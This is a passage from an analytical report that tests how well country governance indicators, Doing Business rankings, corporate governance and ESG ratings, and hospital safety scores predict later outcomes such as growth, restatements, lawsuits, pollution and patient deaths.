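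They then entered income as a logarithm, which fits the data better, and replaced adults' education with secondary school enrolment, which expanded the sample from about 100 countries to about 150. The coefficient was now significantly positive in six cases, significantly negative in seven and not significant in 29. Both changes seem reasonable, but the results combine them, so it is unclear whether the logarithm or the larger sample removed the effect.

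Kaufmann and colleagues also added growth over the previous 20 years to the original regressions for government effectiveness. Recent growth then remained significant in only one year out of five, while long-run growth was at least marginally significant in all five. They argue that this is because effective governments produce decades of growth. Decades of growth could also create a lasting bias in a government's favor among those who rate it, so they repeated the test with a measure of civil service professionalism that Kurtz and Schrank had praised as free of perception bias. Long-run growth was associated with that measure too.

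This last test had only 31 countries, and growth may also pay for a more professional civil service. The evidence for a short-run halo effect is weak, and even in Kurtz and Schrank's specification the effect would account for at most 5.6% of the variation in scores. A slower halo effect from long-run success remains possible.

Kurtz and Schrank also argued that the indicators are biased towards the views of business. Business owners may like low taxes and light regulation even where the public would be better off with higher taxes and more regulation. Kaufmann and colleagues replied that if business people judged governments by special standards, their ratings should agree with one another and differ from everyone else's. They found that one large survey of firms correlated at 0.70 with a survey of ordinary Africans and 0.74 with the World Bank's own assessments, but only 0.43 with another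 survey of firms.

That is decent evidence that business views do not drive the rankings, but it can't settle every case. Kurtz and Schrank give the example of a government that evicts squatters. The landlords will see the eviction as protecting property, and the squatters will see it as an attack on property. Different surveys can produce similar rankings of countries by police effectiveness and still miss a disagreement of this kind.

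Kurtz and Schrank's complaint about unclear concepts holds up better. They traced the definition of "rule of law" through several versions, from respect for the rules that govern interactions to a longer one that covers contracts, police, courts and crime. Italy's score fell from 0.97 in 1996 to 0.37 in 2006, below Tunisia's and Jordan's. Kurtz and Schrank allow that the rule of law in Italy may have got worse, but a reader can't easily tell how much of the fall came from the change in definition. They also ask why the measure gives so little weight to the agencies that enforce laws on food, drugs, workplaces and pollution through inspections.

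Kaufmann and colleagues called Kurtz and Schrank's definition of governance too narrow, and added that the distinctions matter less because the aspects of governance correlate highly across countries. But high correlations make it harder to show that the six scores measure six different things. Han and colleagues found that all six scores correlated with a common factor at between 0.79 and 0.90. The 2025 revision partly addresses Kurtz and Schrank's criticism by including property rights, which they had said were missing, in the definition of the rule of law. It also moved many questions between dimensions, which suggests that the boundaries were never very firm.

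Kurtz and Schrank reported that government effectiveness did not predict growth over the following two years. Kaufmann and colleagues replied that growth over such short periods is mostly noise and that institutions affect it slowly. They added that the same regressions implied that more investment reduces growth, which is hard to believe. These are good reasons to doubt that the result shows governance to be unimportant. But they do not show that the scores predict short-term growth, and Kaufmann and colleagues said they were unconcerned that the scores might not.

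Their best argument about long-run growth starts from income levels. Two hundred years ago, income per person in the richest countries was perhaps three or four times that in the poorest, and the ratio is now about ten times as large. Most of today's gap must therefore come from differences in growth since then, so a correlation between governance scores and current income is indirectly a correlation with very long-run growth. However, the scores begin in 1996, after most of that growth had taken place.

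### Do institutions cause growth?

Glaeser, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2004) objected that the usual indicators of institutions record what rulers choose to do. Economists usually think of institutions as lasting constraints on rulers, such as independent courts. A dictator who leaves investors alone can score well for protecting property even though nothing stops him from seizing their factories later. They also argued that many poor countries escaped poverty through education and good policies, often under dictators, and improved their political institutions afterwards.

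They also suspected that the correlation between income and governance ratings was partly a halo effect. Kaufmann and colleagues replied that the claim was unsupported and that the halo effect would have to be implausibly large. They also defended ratings of expropriation risk against the charge that such ratings measure policy. They argued that a ten-year average of investors' fears indicates something about whether a state respects property, which a count of actual seizures would not.

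That defence is reasonable for a country with a long record, but it doesn't fully answer Glaeser and his co-authors, because a dictator can behave well for ten years and then stop. Counts of events can also miss differences in risk. Knack and Keefer point out that Malawi, like France, had no coups or revolutions between 1974 and 1988, although few investors would have thought property equally safe in both.

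### Doing Business and the rules on paper

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, first published in 2003, measured laws instead of perceptions. Its staff asked local lawyers, accountants and officials about a standard case, such as a company of a given size opening in the country's largest business city. They wanted to know how many steps, days and fees the law required if the owner followed every rule. The final edition, *Doing Business 2020*, ranked 190 economies on ten topics:

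- starting a business
- construction permits
- electricity
- registering property
- credit
- protecting minority investors
- taxes
- trade across borders
- enforcing contracts
- insolvency

Each topic had a score out of 100, and the overall score was their simple average.

A reader could check most of the answers against a statute, and a minister could see which steps lowered the country's score. Djankov, McLiesh and Ramalho (2006), in *Regulation and Growth*, compared 135 countries and estimated that moving from the worst quarter of scores to the best was associated with 2.3 percentage points more growth a year. But the first scores date from 2003, so most of the growth measured in a 2006 paper must have come before them.

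*How Business is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the legal times for construction permits, operating licences and imports with the waits that managers reported in the Enterprise Surveys, which the World Bank also runs. The legal times were a poor guide to firms' experience. Firms facing the same law in the same country often reported very different waits.

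Their explanation is that firms in many poor countries operate through deals rather than rules. Where the law is strict and the state can't enforce it consistently, officials can sell favorable treatment or give it away. A well-connected builder may get a permit in a week while a competitor waits months. Shortening the legal procedure may then change little for either builder, although it will improve the country's *Doing Business* score.

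Governments had strong reasons to want that improvement. In 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018, and by the final edition it had reached 28th. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition, which based the whole country's rank on conditions in Delhi and Mumbai. Many of the reforms were probably useful, since removing pointless paperwork helps businesses even where officials take bribes. But once governments were aiming for a higher rank, a rise in rank became weaker evidence of a better business climate, an example of Goodhart's law.

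*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) describes how a weak state can gain legitimacy and aid by passing a model procurement law, setting up an anti-corruption commission and copying another country's organisation charts, without becoming any better at its work. The book calls this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that have evolved the colouring of poisonous ones. For example, Global Integrity, which compares anti-corruption laws with their enforcement, gave Uganda's laws near-perfect marks but rated their enforcement far lower.

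Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock argue that mimicry lasts because outsiders can see an institution's form much more easily than its function. Donors reward a new law soon after it passes, but learning whether procurement has become cheaper or more honest may take years. The three also warn that copying can do damage, because a new agency may collapse if it takes on tasks before it has the staff to do them.

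### How Doing Business ended

In the last years of *Doing Business*, data irregularities raised some scores more directly. The World Bank paused the report in August 2020 after finding the irregularities, and that December it published corrections for four countries. China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have ranked 63rd instead of 62nd and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th, while the United Arab Emirates stayed at 16th.

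The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, released in September 2021, described pressure from senior Bank leaders to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, denied wrongdoing. She had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, and its board kept her in the job. The Bank ended *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021.

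A change of seven places is small among 190 countries, and the corrections would barely affect a growth regression. But the institution that did the scoring made the changes itself, so rules about how countries report their laws would not have prevented them.

The replacement, *Business Ready* (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives each of its ten topics separate scores for the quality of regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how efficiently things work in practice. The efficiency scores are based partly on the Enterprise Surveys, the same kind of data that Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett had used to question *Doing Business*.

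The Bank publishes B-READY's three parts separately and gives no overall ranking. In the first edition, economies on average scored clearly higher for their regulations than for the public services that support them. Mimicry would show up in that gap. B-READY is too new for anyone to have tested its scores against growth over a useful period.

### What country comparisons can say about cause

A regression can control for variables such as schooling or income, but only those that researchers think of and can measure. Results can also depend heavily on ordinary analytical choices. In the halo dispute, two defensible changes reduced the number of positive results from 32 to 6. With about 150 countries and dozens of plausible controls, researchers on either side can usually find a specification that supports their position.

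For better evidence on whether institutions affect income, economists look for an instrument, a variable that affects income only through institutions. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) used death rates among European settlers. They argue that settlers set up lasting institutions to protect property where they survived, but had less reason to do so where disease killed many of them. Income today can't have caused deaths centuries ago, so it can't have caused the differences in institutional quality that settler mortality predicts.

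The method fails if settler mortality affects income other than through institutions. Glaeser and his co-authors pointed out that settlers also brought their education, which could have raised incomes whatever institutions they built. The data are also contested. Albouy (2012) noted that 36 of the article's 64 countries had mortality rates borrowed from other countries. Even if the instrument is sound, it captures the effect of institutions over centuries, so a government can't use the estimate to predict how much growth to expect from a score five points higher next year.

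Researchers can also study outcomes that depend more directly on what a government does. Knack describes a study by Isham, Kaufmann and Pritchett of hundreds of World Bank projects between 1974 and 1993. Returns on these projects averaged about 16%, and each additional point on a seven-point scale of civil liberties was associated with a return more than 1 percentage point higher. A companion scale of political freedoms showed no such association. Projects are more numerous than countries, and their returns are easier to connect to officials' work, but the study still compared countries that differ in many other ways.

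A stronger design would follow each country over time to test whether growth rises after its governance improves. The comparison would then exclude the effects of anything that stays fixed, such as geography or colonial history. Knack and Keefer decided against this because their ratings hardly changed from year to year, so the effects of the ratings would have been largely excluded too. The Worldwide Governance Indicators have much the same limitation because only about 13% of economies showed a clear change in either direction over twenty years.

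## Company ratings tested against later lawsuits, restatements and pollution

Researchers can test company ratings on thousands of companies, compared with about 150 countries for national ratings. They can also use outcomes that are closer to safety than economic growth is, such as accounting failures, lawsuits and pollution, although the best-known early tests used share prices.

### Takeover defences and share returns

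In *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick scored about 1,500 large US companies on 24 rules that affect the balance of power between managers and shareholders. One of these is the staggered board, where only some directors come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer can't replace the whole board at once. A company gets one point for each rule it has that weakens shareholders' rights, and one for each of two rules strengthening those rights that it lacks. The total is the G-index, and a high score means weak shareholder rights. The score doesn't depend on how strict a rule is, so a company that requires 51% of votes to approve a merger gets the same point as one that requires 90%.

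Gompers and colleagues then calculated the returns of an investor who bought companies with 5 points or fewer and bet against those with 14 or more. From September 1990 to December 1999, this investor would have earned 8.5% a year more than the usual risk factors explain. The scores came before the returns, so this did at least test prediction. But the researchers warned that companies had not adopted the rules at random, and that other observable characteristics could explain up to a third of the difference.

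Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, kept only six of the 24 provisions:

- staggered boards
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- supermajority votes for mergers
- supermajority votes for changes to the company's charter
- poison pills, which make a takeover more expensive by letting other shareholders buy cheap shares once a bidder holds a large stake
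- golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover

Companies with more of these provisions had lower market values and poor returns from 1990 to 2003, so a quarter of the original list was enough to find a similar pattern. More than 300 studies had used the six-item score, called the entrenchment index or E-index, by May 2015, according to Harvard Law School's *More than 300 research papers have applied the Entrenchment Index* (2015).

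### Profits, surprises and errors

Core, Guay and Rusticus (2006), in *Does Weak Governance Cause Weak Stock Returns?*, questioned whether weak shareholder rights had caused the poor returns. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so if investors know that a company's managers waste money, its shares will already be cheap and later returns should be normal. Weak governance can therefore cause poor returns only if it costs more than investors expected.

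They found no sign of such a surprise. Companies with weak shareholder rights earned lower operating profits on their assets in later years, but analysts had forecast this, and the companies' shares did no worse than others when they announced earnings. Takeovers didn't explain the returns either, because buyers acquired companies with weak and strong shareholder rights at about the same rate.

The returns also did not last. From 2000 to 2003, companies with weak shareholder rights had higher returns than those with strong rights, although the reversal was much smaller after adjusting for risk. The result for the 1990s was sensitive to whether the sample included technology companies. In *Does Corporate Governance Matter for Equity Returns?*, Diavatopoulos and Fodor also found a reversal in a longer sample and attributed part of the original result to large companies and the Nasdaq bubble.

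The finding on profits is more relevant to predictive validity than the dispute over returns. Core and colleagues found that the G-index forecast companies' operating performance, whether or not governance caused that performance. A safety rating could likewise forecast accidents perfectly without helping investors earn higher returns, if they already knew which companies were dangerous.

The scores also contained many errors. For *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (2021), Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues collected the charters of 2,715 public companies by hand and coded 28 governance provisions in them, giving some documents to two or three coders to catch inconsistencies. They report an error rate above 80% in the G-index and find that correcting the errors substantially weakens its link with returns. According to ProMarket (2021), the errors became more common in the 2000s, even as the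 index gained attention.

An 80% error rate can arise even when few items are wrong, because one wrong item can make a company's total wrong. If each item had a 7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 82% of companies would have at least one error among their 24 items. Purely random errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so correcting them should have strengthened the result. The correction weakened it instead, so some of the errors probably happened to correlate with returns.

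### Four commercial ratings

Investors can also buy governance ratings, and the firms that sold them after the Enron and WorldCom scandals made strong claims for them. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008), in *Rating the Ratings*, tested four such ratings, dated 31 December 2005, against what happened to the companies afterwards. The raters used quite different methods:

- Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) calculated its Corporate Governance Quotient (CGQ) from 64 variables in company filings and surveys. It weighted them by their correlation with risk and past performance.
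- GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) collected hundreds of metrics with only three possible answers: yes, no and not disclosed. It weighted them by how much they interested investors.
- The Corporate Library (TCL) relied on its analysts' judgement instead of a checklist. They looked at the board, executive pay, takeover defences and accounting, and gave each company a grade from A to F.
- Audit Integrity used a statistical model to look for patterns typical of fraud, mainly in accounting data. Its rating was called Accounting and Governance Risk (AGR).

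If all four ratings measured the same quality well, they would be strongly correlated. CGQ and GMI had a correlation of 0.48, but the other five pairs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.08. Suppose that CGQ and GMI are correlated only because they reflect one hidden quality equally well. Each would then have a correlation of about 0.69 with that quality, since 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.48. TCL's grades, which had correlations of 0.02 and −0.01 with the two ratings, would hardly reflect it at all. They might reflect something else or be mostly noise.

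CGQ and GMI may also agree because they use similar data. TCL's separate checklist of best practices, which it left out of its grades, had a correlation of 0.45 with CGQ and 0.32 with GMI.

### What the ratings predicted

Daines and colleagues looked at two kinds of failure, restatements and class-action lawsuits. About 6% of the companies made a restatement involving revenue or expenses, which means they corrected accounts they had already published. Within two years, about 3.5% faced a class-action lawsuit, which is one that many shareholders bring together.

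The table gives the change in the odds of each event for a company whose rating was one standard deviation better. The restatement figures control for size, debt and other financial variables, and the lawsuit figures control for size, share trading and volatility. An asterisk marks results significant at the 1% level.

| Rating | Correlation between 2005 and 2006 ratings | Odds of a restatement | Odds of a lawsuit |
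|---|---|---|---|
| AGR (accounting model) | 0.56 | −27%* | −33%* |
| GMI (yes/no metrics) | 0.82 | −33%* | −27%* |
| TCL (analysts' grades) | 0.61 | −4% | −14% |
| CGQ (weighted variables) | 0.85 | −8% | +1% |

AGR and GMI predicted both events. A fall of a third in the odds would reduce a 7% chance of a restatement to just under 5%, which is useful to know but leaves most of the uncertainty. CGQ, perhaps the most visible of the four ratings, changed least from year to year but was a poor predictor of either event.

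The result for CGQ depends somewhat on the sample. Among the roughly 1,400 companies that had all four ratings and enough financial data, a better CGQ did predict fewer restatements. Its relationship with lawsuits depends on the controls. Without them, a better CGQ was associated with 46% higher odds of a lawsuit. That may be mostly because large companies both score better and attract more lawsuits.

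ISS's way of choosing weights may also have weakened CGQ's predictions. ISS said it had run more than 4,000 statistical tests for links between its variables and measures of risk and performance. Even if none of the variables were related to those measures, about 200 of the tests would be significant at the 5% level, so some of CGQ's weights may have reflected chance.

ISS also changed its model over time. CGQ's sub-scores for takeover defences in 2005 and 2006 had a correlation of only 0.25, compared with 0.94 for TCL's. Companies rarely change these defences, so the changes to ISS's model probably caused much of the movement in CGQ's sub-scores.

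Daines and colleagues point out that a company restates its accounts only if someone notices the mistake. A company with weak auditors may therefore have bad accounts and no restatements. This detection bias in the outcome data would make good governance look less useful than it is. TCL's grades have a different problem, because an F could go to a company that was already bankrupt.

### More restatements caught, more false alarms

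Daines and colleagues tested how many bad companies an investor could identify with the GMI rating, which a significant coefficient doesn't measure. They used the 1,489 companies with a GMI rating and the necessary financial data, of which 108 later restated their accounts. They first estimated each company's chance of a restatement from the financial control variables alone, and flagged every company with a chance above 10%. Then they added the GMI rating and repeated both steps.

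| | Controls only | Controls and GMI |
|---|---|---|
| Restating companies flagged, of 108 | 11 | 28 |
| Other companies flagged, of 1,381 | 87 | 212 |
| Share of flagged companies that restated | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| Share of all companies classified correctly | 87.6% | 80.4% |

With GMI, the model caught 17 more restatements but raised 125 more false alarms. Flagging no companies would have classified 92.7% of them correctly, better than either model. It would also have missed every restatement, so the comparison is a little unfair to the rating. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the event is rare and missing it is worse than raising a false alarm.

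Adding GMI was worthwhile if missing a restatement cost more than about 7.4 times (125 / 17) as much as a false alarm. An investor deciding which companies to examine more closely might accept that ratio, but one who would sell the shares of every flagged company might not.

The share of flagged companies that restated hardly changed, so GMI mainly led the model to flag more companies. The number flagged rose by 142, and 17 of these (12%) restated. Picking 142 of the remaining companies at random would have caught about ten. The rating therefore added some information, but the rise from 11 to 28 restating companies caught overstates how much. A fairer test would lower the controls-only model's cutoff until it also flagged 240 companies, then compare how many restating companies each model caught.

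Daines and colleagues ran a similar test of whether AGR predicts lawsuits. Of 5,368 companies, 191 were sued. Adding the rating to the model raised the number of sued companies it identified from 34 to 43, and false alarms from 209 to 237. The break-even ratio (28 extra false alarms for 9 more sued companies identified) is about 3.1, clearly better than for GMI and restatements, but the model still failed to identify 148 of the 191.

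All these figures are probably optimistic, because the working paper fits and tests each model on the same companies, and the results would usually be worse for new ones. The published version, *Rating the ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010), also concludes that commercial ratings do not predict outcomes precisely or strongly enough to support most raters' claims.

### Why accounting data did better than CGQ

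AGR had the strongest results for lawsuits, operating performance and share returns, and it also predicted restatements. An obvious explanation is that it measures something closer to the outcome. An independent board can prevent a restatement only if its directors ask about the accounts, understand the answers and make managers correct any errors. Unusual revenue figures may already be a symptom of the problem, so fewer steps separate them from a restatement.

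TCL's ratings partly support this explanation. Its overall grade didn't predict restatements, but its accounting sub-score did. Each standard deviation increase in the sub-score was associated with about 22% lower odds of a restatement, after controls. Combining the accounting concerns with judgements about pay, boards and takeovers seems to have hidden this relationship. TCL's grade fell with the number of areas of concern, so a serious accounting problem and an overpaid chief executive could lower it by the same amount.

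However, closeness to the outcome can't be the whole explanation. GMI used governance metrics and predicted restatements at least as well as AGR, while CGQ's sub-score for auditing didn't predict them at all. GMI's metrics included compliance with securities regulations and stock exchange rules, which may have helped, but the study doesn't separate their effect from that of the others. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a rater should show the items closest to the outcome separately instead of averaging them into an overall score.

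Timing may also partly explain AGR's success with restatements. The restatements concerned accounts for 2004 to 2007, and Audit Integrity had produced its ratings by the end of 2005. Some of the accounts it analysed may already have been wrong, in which case the model was detecting existing errors before the companies disclosed them. That is useful to an investor, but it is different from forecasting that a company with sound accounts will later publish bad ones.

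A company with an AGR rating one standard deviation better later had a return on assets 2.6 percentage points higher, but the difference fell to 0.5 points after controlling for the previous year's return. Companies that do well one year tend to do well the next, so a rating built from financial statements can predict later returns without measuring how well a company is run.

### Environmental strengths and concerns

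Environmental ratings can be tested against physical outcomes. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) compared companies' pollution and violations of environmental rules with their marks from KLD Research & Analytics, then the most widely used social rater. KLD gave separate marks for environmental "strengths", such as pollution prevention and recycling, and "concerns", such as regulatory problems and large emissions.

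Companies with more KLD concerns had slightly more pollution and violations in later years, and the difference was statistically significant. The concerns were also fairly good summaries of past performance. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations. Chatterji and colleagues also found that a rater could have forecast pollution better than KLD did by making better use of public data.

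This pattern makes sense if KLD's concerns mostly record harm and its strengths mostly record efforts to avoid it. A factory that polluted heavily last year usually has much the same equipment this year. A recycling programme may have little effect on a company's largest sources of pollution, and a company with many such sources has more reason to start programmes. If so, KLD's concerns predicted pollution partly because they already measured outcomes.

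AGR's value to investors also lay almost entirely in identifying the worst companies. Companies in its worst tenth returned 0.86% a month less than risk factors would explain, while those in its best tenth returned 0.21% more and the other 80% returned 0.12% more. A good rating may mean only that the rater found nothing wrong, which is weaker evidence than a known problem.

### Why raters disagree

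Later research has examined disagreement among raters that score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, known as ESG. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, with an average of 0.54. They divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope is the choice of what to include. One rater may count political lobbying while another leaves it out.
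- Measurement is the choice of evidence for the same subject. One rater may judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of labour cases in court.
- Weight is how much each subject counts towards the total.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Publishing an index under different weights, as the OECD recommends, would therefore reveal only a small part of the disagreement in this case. Comparing two raters' evidence for individual items will often explain more about why they disagree on a company, whether in ESG or in AI safety.

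Berg and his co-authors also found that a rater who thinks well of a company overall tends to give it better marks in individual categories, so marks in ten categories may partly reflect a single opinion.

### How companies respond to a poor rating

Ratings can also change the behaviour they are supposed to predict. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) studied companies that KLD rated for the first time when it expanded its coverage. The companies did not choose to be rated, and KLD did not add them in response to a sudden change in their conduct, which reduces the risk of selection bias. According to Duurzaam Ondernemen, the study covered nearly 600 US firms, and those with poor initial ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others.

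Some of that improvement might have happened anyway. A company that has an unusually bad year is likely to do better the next, and one with high emissions has more room to reduce them. Still, the result fits the idea that a poor rating can embarrass managers into making real changes, especially when those changes are cheap.

A useful rating can look like a bad predictor if poorly rated companies improve out of embarrassment. Suppose poorly rated companies average ten violations a year and well-rated companies average six. If the poorly rated companies then cut their violations to seven, the gap falls from four to one. An analyst who compared the ratings with later violations would find only a weak relationship, because the rating had already helped to reduce violations.

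Companies can also respond in ways that help only their score. Daines and colleagues describe a survey in which directors ranked ISS as the third strongest influence on their boards, after institutional investors and analysts. Daines and colleagues also heard that managers were changing practices to raise their ratings. ISS seems to have made little use of CGQ when it advised shareholders how to vote. A company that scored 28.5 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, was only about 6 percentage points more likely to get ISS's support for a proposal.

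One of the easiest ways for a company to earn extra credit on CGQ was to have its directors take courses run by ISS. RiskMetrics, which had bought ISS in 2007, announced in February 2010 that it was dropping CGQ, according to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010). The replacement rated companies in four categories, with no overall score and no credit for the courses.

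## Hospital safety-practice scores and patient deaths

Researchers can test a safety index more closely on hospitals than on companies. Many hospitals fill in the same checklist of safety practices, and researchers can compare each hospital's answers with the deaths in its discharge records. Detection bias matters less for deaths than for most outcomes, because a hospital records a death whether or not it has looked for mistakes.

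Analysts adjust death rates for how ill the patients were by using data from many hospitals to estimate each patient's chance of dying, given their age, diagnosis and other illnesses. They add up these chances for each hospital's patients to get its expected number of deaths. A hospital with 40 deaths when 50 were expected has done better than one with 20 deaths when 16 were expected.

### The Leapfrog survey

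The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit backed by employers that buy health care for their staff, has surveyed US hospitals since 2001. Thomas's *Study Casts Doubt on Influential Hospital Safety Survey* explains that in 2004 the group added questions about 27 safety practices, such as requiring hand washing, employing enough nurses and promoting a culture of safety. Hospitals completed the survey themselves, and Leapfrog sorted them into quarters by score.

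Leslie Kernisan, Adams Dudley and their co-authors tested this score in a 2009 article in *JAMA*. They compared death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, at 155 urban hospitals that had completed the 2006 survey. Together, the hospitals had over 1.7 million discharges.

| Quarter of hospitals, by score | Adjusted death rate in hospital |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.97% |
| Second | 2.04% |
| Third | 1.96% |
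| Highest | 2.00% |

Leapfrog later cut the list to 13 practices, and Thomas reports that the shorter version did not correlate with death rates either.

The study is less powerful than its number of patients makes it look, because the score differs only between hospitals and the sample size that matters most is therefore 155. With 155 hospitals, the approximate formula for correlations given earlier puts the chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.22 at 80%, and the chance of detecting one of 0.10 at 24%. The study is therefore decent evidence against a strong relationship but weak evidence against a small one.

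Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, objected in the comments on a blog post by Harlow (2009) that the sample was small and that the practices were very new when the hospitals reported on them. The practices also counted for only 15% of the score in Leapfrog's own scheme for rewarding hospitals. Kernisan and Dudley agreed that their results raised questions about only one of the survey's four parts. An earlier study had found that the other three, which cover computerised prescriptions, intensive care staffing and performance on complex procedures, did correlate with deaths. The two researchers still thought that the safe practices mattered, but suggested that the questionnaire might not be a good way to find out whether hospitals followed them.

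### Trauma, surgery and infections

Glance, Dick and Osler (2011) later studied trauma patients in *Relationship between Leapfrog Safe Practices Survey and outcomes in trauma* and found essentially no relationship between the practices and the patients' outcomes. They counted infections such as sepsis and pneumonia as well as deaths, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

Qian, Lustik and colleagues (2011), in *Association Between Leapfrog Safe Practices Score and Hospital Mortality in Major Surgery*, studied 18,565 heart bypass operations, 2,777 repairs of the abdominal aorta and 25,067 hip replacements. They reported no association between deaths and the total score, computerised prescriptions or intensive care staffing. The last two results weaken Binder's point about the rest of the survey, at least for these operations.

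The odds ratio for the total score was 1.000 (95% confidence interval 0.999 to 1.001). The width of this interval depends on the score's unit. If the ratio is for a single point, the odds of death could still differ by about 10% in either direction between hospitals 100 points apart (0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90).

*Dissecting Leapfrog* (Smith, Reichert and Ameling, 2017) used data from 2013, when the practices were no longer new. It compared the scores of 1,089 hospitals with infection rates and penalties from Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. None of the eight practice measures was associated with the rates of two catheter-related infections. One measure, on feedback, was associated with 14% lower odds of a penalty for conditions that patients acquire in hospital. If the researchers tested all eight measures against both infections and two kinds of penalty, they ran 32 tests,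 and chance alone would produce one or two significant results.

### Treatments that patients received

Measures of treatment have predicted patient deaths better than safety-practice scores have. Werner and Bradlow (2006), in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*, studied 3,657 hospitals and ten process measures, which record how often patients got a recommended treatment or test. One was the share of heart attack patients who got aspirin on arrival.

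They compared hospitals at the 75th percentile of performance with those at the 25th, and hospitals that did well on every measure for a condition with those that did badly on every one. The table shows how many percentage points lower the death rate was at the better-performing hospitals. The ranges cover deaths in hospital, within 30 days and within a year.

| Condition | 75th percentile compared with 25th | High on every measure compared with low on every measure |
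|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Pneumonia | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| Heart failure | 0.1 to 0.2 | −1.3 to −3.8 (not significant) |

The heart attack results are the most convincing. The difference of 1.2 percentage points equals 12 fewer deaths within a year for every 1,000 patients. For heart failure, hospitals that did well on both measures had more deaths, although this could easily be due to chance.

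Another study of the same programme, by Ashish Jha and colleagues, found that patients at high-performing hospitals had 7% to 15% lower odds of death in each of three conditions, according to the Commonwealth Fund (2007). The two studies' results are closer than they look, because this one is a relative difference, which sounds more favourable than the absolute difference in the other. If 10% of patients die, cutting the odds by 7% to 15% lowers the death rate to between 9.4% and 8.6%.

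The treatments explain only part of the difference in deaths. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008), in *Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care*, calculated how many deaths the measured treatments should prevent, using the clinical studies that had justified them. For most of the heart attack measures, the actual gap in deaths between hospitals was three times what they calculated. A hospital that reliably gives aspirin probably also does other things well that no one measures, so a regulator who makes a low-scoring hospital give more aspirin may get only about a third of the apparent improvement.

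### Accreditation

Accreditation relies on inspection rather than self-report. A US hospital must pass a review by a private accreditor or a state agency to get Medicare payments. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, sends surveyors unannounced every 18 to 36 months, mainly to check structure and process.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-reviewed ones, using over 4.2 million admissions of older patients. For 15 medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at state-reviewed ones. Death rates after six kinds of surgery were the same, at 2.4%. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for medical conditions (22.4% versus 23.2%) but slightly worse ratings from patients.

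Lam and colleagues' conclusion that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality is a bit strong. The mortality difference for medical conditions had a P value of 0.03, which missed their threshold only because they had lowered it to 0.0125 to allow for four main comparisons. The confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 0.8 points, so a small difference in favour of accreditation is quite plausible.

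Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that the two groups were too different to compare. Of the state-reviewed hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital, while the sickest patients tend to go to large teaching hospitals. The billing data also lacked measures of illness severity. Lam and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and teaching status, but adjustment can do little when one group has almost no large hospitals. They expected a bias in the opposite direction, because richer hospitals can more easily pay for accreditation, but the data can't show which bias was larger.

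Pellegrini also calculated that the differences for medical patients amounted to 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions among 3 million patients. The multiplication is correct, but it attributes the whole difference to accreditation. Even a perfect comparison would only show how one kind of inspection compares with another, since state agencies inspect the other hospitals every year. AHRQ's summary of the study suggests that the two kinds of inspection may have become more alike.

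Other studies are more positive. According to Pellegrini, the Joint Commission counted 170 articles on accreditation or certification, 135 of them favourable. The Commission has an obvious interest in the answer, but an academic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, also found that 15 of 24 studies of patient outcomes were positive, five showed no effect and none was negative overall. Such counts give small studies as much weight as large ones and miss any unpublished null results.

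Danish research comes closer to testing a score, because it compares hospitals by how fully they met the accreditation standards. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that patients at hospitals with high compliance were less likely to die within 30 days, but not less likely to be readmitted. In South Korea, *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals gained accreditation. Staffing and patients had not changed much, but better treatment everywhere could also explain the fall. The study also found fewer deaths at hospitals that met the patient-care criteria than at those that did not. This comparison and the Danish one suggest that the degree of compliance, as judged by outsiders, can provide information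 that a simple pass does not.

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) followed the same hospitals before, during and after inspections, because comparisons between hospitals can't rule out every other difference between them.

### Grades that already contain outcomes

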